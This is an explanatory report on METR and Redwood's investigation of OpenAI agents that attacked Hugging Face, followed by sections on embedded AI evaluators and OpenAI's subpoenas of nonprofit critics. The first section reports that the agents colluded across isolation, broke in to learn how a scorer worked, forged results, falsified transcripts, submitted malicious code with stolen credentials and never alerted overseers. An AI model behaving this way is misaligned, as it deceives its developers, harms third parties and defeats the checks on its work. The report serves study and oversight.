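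OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 of them in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others in curly brackets.

Some redactions prevent readers from checking an argument. For instance, the investigators first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity from the records. They believed this was too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering it. Not much depends on that number, but readers have to take the investigators' word for it, and would have to do the same if it mattered more.

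The investigators had one useful protection, a title-page statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. If the company had insisted on hiding a major finding, the investigators could not honestly have printed that statement, and its absence would have warned readers. The statement does not cover changes the investigators made themselves after hearing OpenAI's comments.

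### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed parts of this, including the message boards. The outside report added the most detail about why the agents acted as they did and about their attempts to falsify records.

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had little use for solutions. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software by a specified route and bring back a hidden code as proof. The test's designers estimate that the specified route does not work for 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Within hours, agents on the message board had found a general way to produce the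 codes without breaking in. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the forged codes would have passed.

The correction affects what a developer should fix. If agents steal answers, the developer can lock the answers away. Agents that cooperate to defeat whatever checks their work are a more general problem, because developers rely on automatic checks throughout training and testing.

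The investigators discovered the falsified records only on their third visit, once they had fuller transcripts. Some agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such false entries. The investigators found only small trials that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also highlighted that only a handful of agents considered alerting anyone at OpenAI, and none did.

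OpenAI's own report ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outsiders' report, and many of its details were already public, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review, criticized OpenAI's report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. Readers who want to judge the agents' behaviour from direct quotations therefore depend on the outsiders' report. OpenAI says it has since begun to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions more closely, but the investigators did not assess whether the new monitoring works.

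### An OpenAI model read most of the evidence

Most of the transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It searched the transcripts, classified the agents' behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only some of it. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack.

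The model made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first copy had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the plan.

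Wijk and colleagues found no specific instance in which the model lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed. The investigators could count messages and trace a sample of them to their authors, so this uncertainty affects those findings less. It is much harder to establish that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that depends on a lenient reader having missed very little. That conclusion is also one of the more reassuring for OpenAI. Using another developer's model, run on OpenAI's premises, would have been a useful check because it would have reduced the risk of a model favouring copies of itself.

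### Who pays METR

METR's policy is not to accept payment from developers for assessments like this one. It does accept free use of their models, and the three investigators used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI. That is a large gift in kind, though it could not pay anyone's salary and they used it on the investigation. OpenAI also limited how fast they could use the models, and had raised that limit tenfold by the third visit.

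METR is funded by donations. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; Schmidt Sciences; the Packard Foundation; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. With this range of donors, METR does not need a developer's money to survive.

METR has had to decide whether to accept donations from developers' employees, many of whom care about AI safety and some of whom are rich. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. Under the stricter rule on its more recent donation page, METR refuses any gift made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes also acknowledged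 that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". One difficulty is recruitment, because AI companies offer rapidly rising pay to people METR would like to hire.

### How a company can influence a critic it does not pay

After OpenAI commented on their drafts, Wijk and colleagues corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

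An investigator may have to decide whether to put a company's slow response in the opening paragraph or on page 20. Either choice can be accurate, but the first will annoy the company much more. Other developers will read the report too, and they can decline to invite METR without giving a reason. METR also needs their goodwill for work other than incident reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its use of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

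An investigator might choose page 20 out of a sincere belief that outside investigations make AI safer and should continue, since moving one paragraph seems a small concession for the next invitation. But the same reasoning applies every time, so a series of reports could each be a little milder than the evidence warrants without containing a false statement. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

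It is hard to tell how much this happened at OpenAI. The published report is unflattering. It shows hundreds of the company's agents attacking another business, and it describes the limits of its own evidence at length. But it also repeatedly praises OpenAI's openness, and an outsider cannot know which passages were sharper in earlier drafts. A list of the changes OpenAI requested, with the investigators' responses, would settle much of this. It was honest and useful to admit the pressure, but the next team will face it too.

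### Whether the investigators should have accepted the terms

Some readers concluded that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions, selected the early data, redacted the text and could have ended the visits at any time. In their view, the company got credit for outside scrutiny without really submitting to it. One reader argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that important events fell outside the dates OpenAI had chosen.

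Wijk and colleagues reply that it is valuable to bring in independent researchers while a company's own inquiry is still under way. They note that OpenAI answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary on Redwood's website, called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to disclose this much.

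On balance, the investigators were right to stay. If they had left after the first visit, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, with few of the agents' own words and perhaps without the falsified transcripts. But they could have bargained harder over the scope, because OpenAI had already announced that METR would assess the incident and a public withdrawal would have embarrassed it.

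The critics have a stronger case about the word "independent", because OpenAI decided which parts of the incident the investigators could examine. The word therefore doesn't fit an account of the whole incident, though it fits the conclusions on the seven questions reasonably well, since the evidence was nearly complete by the end and the title page told readers about redactions. OpenAI's control over the scope also makes the precedent less attractive, because another developer could offer an evaluator two days and a few narrow questions, point to OpenAI's example, and never extend the visit.

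### What an air-accident investigator can demand

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aircraft accidents. It depends on manufacturers for expertise, much as METR depended on OpenAI's researchers, and invites manufacturers to join investigations as "parties". But federal law gives the NTSB powers that METR lacked.

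| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the investigation | OpenAI's invitation | A duty in federal law |
| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI; seven agreed questions | The facts, circumstances and probable cause, as the Board sees them |
| Evidence | Data and interviews on request | Power to enter premises, inspect records, test parts and issue subpoenas |
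| Money | Donations, plus free use of OpenAI's models | Mainly funds from Congress |
| The company's part in the report | Comments on drafts and the right to redact | Technical help and proposed findings, but no veto |
| Trade secrets | Redaction at OpenAI's discretion | Publication allowed where needed to protect health and safety, normally after the owner has had a chance to comment |
| Response to the findings | Voluntary | The Transportation Department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days |

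The aviation rule on trade secrets is especially relevant to AI because a trade secret can itself be dangerous, as Balesni believed of the design he opposed. OpenAI had the final say over such material, whereas under the aviation rule the owner can object, but the Board decides after weighing the objection against public safety.

The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, so, like the jester, it has no power over the decision itself. But it can keep investigating a company after a dispute with it. After a fatal Tesla crash in California in 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation because the company had released information before investigators had vetted it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The investigation continued, and the NTSB published its findings in 2020.

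No public authority sent METR into OpenAI, and none could send it back in. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the AI Security Institute, so officials can learn from what it finds. But if OpenAI had ended the visits after the first two days, the investigators could only have published what they had found by then, after OpenAI redacted it.

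## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Seventeen days after METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outsiders a more lasting place inside his company. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Reuters quoted his condition that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

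The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the offer, and he too promised "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed on 29 September along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, requires much less. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work. A developer could arguably satisfy it by having an outside firm spend a week reading its safety documents. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. When OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November, it cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge.

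### Anthropic pays its first evaluator

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

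Accenture's business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its AI model, Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to their clients why they had recommended the model.

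Anthropic has since said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard, since it has hundreds of thousands of employees and could survive without Anthropic's business. But a firm can profit a good deal from another company's reputation without depending on that company.

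### The dispute over who controls the reports

In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a competitor. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had advanced.

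Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

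Anthropic's reply therefore confirmed part of the story. A right of approval is editorial control, which Amodei had ruled out in his essay a month earlier. A trial period is reasonable in itself, since a new evaluator may misread a test or reveal a secret. But Anthropic could address a misreading by commenting on the draft, and protect a secret by redacting it. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets.

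The terms OpenAI describes as its usual practice are also more generous than those of a pilot it had run that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

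### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend.

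METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

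UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. American regulators station examiners in the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question staff for years at a time. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but not the legal position. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices.

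Regulators generally keep bank examination reports confidential, but they can still use their powers to act on them. METR's influence comes almost entirely from what it can tell the public, so a redaction weakens METR far more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving little for its own tests. METR can have AI models do much of the reading, as it did at OpenAI, but its staff then have to find the models' mistakes.

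Bank supervision also shows what can go wrong when examiners stay for years. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed said it had dismissed her because of her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit. If her account is right, her own agency gave way to the bank's view even though it had the legal power that METR lacks. METR's staff come from the same small field as the people they now share an office with, so they risk what Kwak calls cultural capture even though they take no money.

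### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators. Two reports that METR published on 5 November suggest that Anthropic cannot suppress evaluators' conclusions but is much more able to withhold their evidence. Both reports came from an earlier project that Anthropic treats as separate from the embedded programme, but METR had a similar right to disclose redactions.

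In the main report, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It worked with internal data and staff interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, and it explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released, which an outsider without access could not have done.

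METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

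Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give competitors "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

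This is a serious argument, and the risk he describes is probably real. But the redaction that protects the public also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how far it serves each purpose. A second evaluator or a government tester could read the full evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would give competitors no roadmap, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

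The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more awkward for Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much development was speeding up.

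Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Investors may well welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before, so the headline finding was not a hard test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism. METR's statement that the company's own risk report had understated the matter was a harder test, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

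OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of its training). Each evaluator's access depends on its task. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

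| Evaluator | Task and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards, backed by a five-year investment | Details unsettled in early October | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new evaluators |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited to the task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of risk assessment staff, without model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
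| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people study for four months whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential material and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
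| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The reinforcement learning mentioned in METR's row is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for.

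METR takes no fee for such assessments, whereas Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is closer to that of a contractor. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that mainly helps a developer's researchers fix their models does a different job from one that informs the public.

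Apollo's task bears most directly on the October dismissals. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is close to what Balesni, Korbak and Wang were arguing about when OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI deserves credit, even from critics of the agreements, for agreeing to let outsiders publish a judgement on one of the most sensitive questions it faces.

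### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the logs and they show the gap, it can publish the claim. If it doesn't have the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined, but it must leave the engineer's claim out of the report.

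The rule is sensible because engineers get things wrong or know only part of a story, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. The right to report a refusal is also valuable, since OpenAI would have to consider how its silence would look.

But a request for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, so there are few possible sources. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to warn an outsider without telling a manager could not do it this way. Korbak's dismissal six weeks earlier gives his former colleagues another reason to be cautious.

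OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it does little to uncover a problem that only one frightened engineer knows about.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters summarises the conditions as independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. In October, METR added its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

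METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to giving evaluators control of their findings. Apollo's agreement also gives it a fair amount of control, since OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a conclusion is unflattering, although the rule on conversations limits this freedom. Transluce has less control because it cannot speak publicly about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. SecureBio does not control its findings while Anthropic must approve what it publishes, and neither does Faculty if Anthropic treats it as a new evaluator. METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it direct its own research, but only on one training run. Goodfire can publish what it learns, but its work is not mainly meant for the public.

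Only METR, at Anthropic, has anything close to broad access, but it is barred from information about model architecture, which will make it harder to judge whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's evaluators can closely examine the material they are given, including checkpoints and training data, but the company has decided what they may look for.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to write into a contract, because a company can decline to renew it. Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to follow the six-week review with a longer one in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Signing a longer contract at the outset would remove much of the pressure on evaluators to be polite in their first report.

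Anthropic's record with METR is encouraging on this point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that the report had several faults, including a staff survey with too small a sample that provided little information about the overall level of risk. Anthropic afterwards gave METR eleven weeks with its internal data, and then an office. This is better evidence than a promise, but one case does not prove that Anthropic would react the same way to a finding that threatened a product launch.

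### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that nobody had a good answer. Korbak and Wang also regard the November agreements as a retreat from the pledge. All three have a dispute with the company, but other researchers who were not dismissed have reached the same view.

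Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would struggle to do the job. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what evaluators have missed.

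The agreements also leave out verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, a task Anthropic itself assigned to embedded evaluators in September. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this. Apollo could find that a model behaves well without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a promised test to meet a launch date.

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. There are good reasons to start small. A narrow question, such as whether a training run rewarded deception, is more likely to get a clear answer than a general inquiry into whether OpenAI is safe, and it exposes fewer secrets while both sides learn to work together. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but thinks the collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first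 step.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI in August, gives a different reason for modesty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with full access to OpenAI would face that problem. Apollo's four claims are a step towards solving it, because they are specific enough to be refuted. But Cotra mainly argues that the field cannot develop standards if readers have to trust private judgements, so she would presumably want Apollo to publish its verdicts together with the evidence for them, which OpenAI can redact.

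The critics are right about Altman's pledge. He promised employee-like access, which four short or narrow projects with restricted conversations do not provide. The projects probably do satisfy the Accord, which requires much less. The agreements may still produce valuable reports, and OpenAI had no legal duty to sign any of them.

OpenAI could also have let METR study something more revealing without giving it access to everything. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI instead offered one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. An evaluator with an employee's access could start reading about the losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit without first negotiating what it may examine.

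## The nonprofit critics that OpenAI subpoenaed

Nathan Calvin, who called METR's assignment at OpenAI extremely narrow, works for Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. He did not need OpenAI's permission to criticize the assignment. OpenAI neither pays Encode's staff nor gives them special access to its models, so it cannot withdraw pay or access in response to criticism. But in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages.

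### What the groups had campaigned for

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and a nonprofit board still controlled the business in December 2024, when the company proposed ending that control. According to Fortune, OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. It also needed approval from the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Groups with no influence over OpenAI could therefore try to persuade the attorneys general instead.

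The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, had been especially active. Johnston borrowed some of his methods from groups that monitor companies' treatment of animals. In June 2025, The Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed from a research charity into a commercial company. More than 10,000 people signed an open letter, also organised by Johnston, that asked OpenAI to explain the restructuring.

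Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. The group worked mainly on legislation. It backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, the law whose whistleblower rules might cover the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. While legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports Calvin's view that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

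### What OpenAI demanded

A third-party subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony in a lawsuit between other people. In American federal courts, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing, and the lawyer must then drop the request or ask the court to enforce it. Ignoring a valid subpoena can be contempt of court.

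Elon Musk filed the lawsuit to stop the restructuring. He had co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI. In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names them. OpenAI also personally served Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

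| Group | Its campaign on OpenAI | Known connection to Musk or his lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Two open letters on the restructuring | Filed a brief supporting some of his arguments; denies any funding or contact |
| The Midas Project | *The OpenAI Files* and an open letter | Denies any funding or contact |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | An open letter to the attorneys general | None shown |
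| Ekō | A petition to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control | None shown |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California to protect the charity's assets | Had told OpenAI months earlier that it had none |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Sponsored a bill that could have blocked the restructuring | Made arguments like his; denies funding |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI generally | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 |

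The subpoena to Encode contained nine requests, which thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints in full. Most concerned Musk, the Future of Life Institute, or Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In three much broader requests, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates; all documents about OpenAI's governance; and all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. For Calvin, that included private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

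Johnston said the demand to The Midas Project amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The demand did not mention SB 53. OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 and the bill that could have blocked the restructuring.

### Whether Musk was behind the critics

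OpenAI had some reason to look for allies of Musk. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the company, and court filings show he had approached Zuckerberg about joining the investors, although Fortune (2026) reports that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up. OpenAI had also filed a counterclaim accusing Musk of years of harassment. On 12 August, a week before Johnston's subpoena arrived, the judge refused to dismiss it, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, that would have been relevant evidence.

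Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Encode had quickly sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funders, and that a subpoena is a routine way to find out more. He said the word "all" in the SB 53 request was standard language that lawyers on both sides expect to narrow. He also said that OpenAI's law firm had phoned Calvin to schedule the deputy's visit.

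Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later joined one of the campaigns against the restructuring, published a detailed reply, which thezvi reproduces. Encode was not a party to the lawsuit but had filed an amicus brief (an outsider's opinion offered to the court), which included information on its funding. Three of the other groups had filed nothing in the case, but they had all criticised the restructuring. That looked to Page like the real reason OpenAI chose them. He also pointed out that a company has no general right to know who funds its critics.

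Kwon was suspicious of The Midas Project partly because of its timing, and described it as suddenly formed. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. That dates its founding to about March 2024, soon after Musk filed his first suit on 29 February. But anyone starting an AI watchdog that spring had plenty of other reasons to be interested in OpenAI. Johnston also remembered saying that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked saintly beside it, which he would have been unlikely to say if Musk were paying him.

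There was more reason to suspect the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which was new and had not disclosed its donors. NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* reports that OpenAI filed a complaint against the coalition with California's political ethics regulator. According to Techreport, the coalition told reporters that its money came from various sources, including relatives of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer who criticised the company before his death in 2024.

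OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk paid or directed any of the seven groups over the restructuring. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin's explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, was that the company struggled to believe in "people who just, like, actually care about this". In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* reported that Kwon had asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate Musk's conduct. OpenAI then won the trial against Musk, but the trial settled his own claims, and its result is little evidence about who was paying Encode.

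In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's part in it for the time being. That order covered only part of what OpenAI wanted from the nonprofits, and the company served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena on 2 October.

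OpenAI's subpoena of Encode seems never to have come before a judge. Encode sent a written objection and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI did not reply. In October, Kwon wrote that the period for collecting evidence had closed, "and that's that".

OpenAI may have made such broad requests to intimidate its critics, as Calvin believes. Or it may have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, which the technology journalist Timothy Lee thought possible, though he wasn't sure it was any better. Kwon's defence makes the second explanation less comforting, because by October OpenAI's leadership knew exactly what the lawyers had asked for and called it routine.

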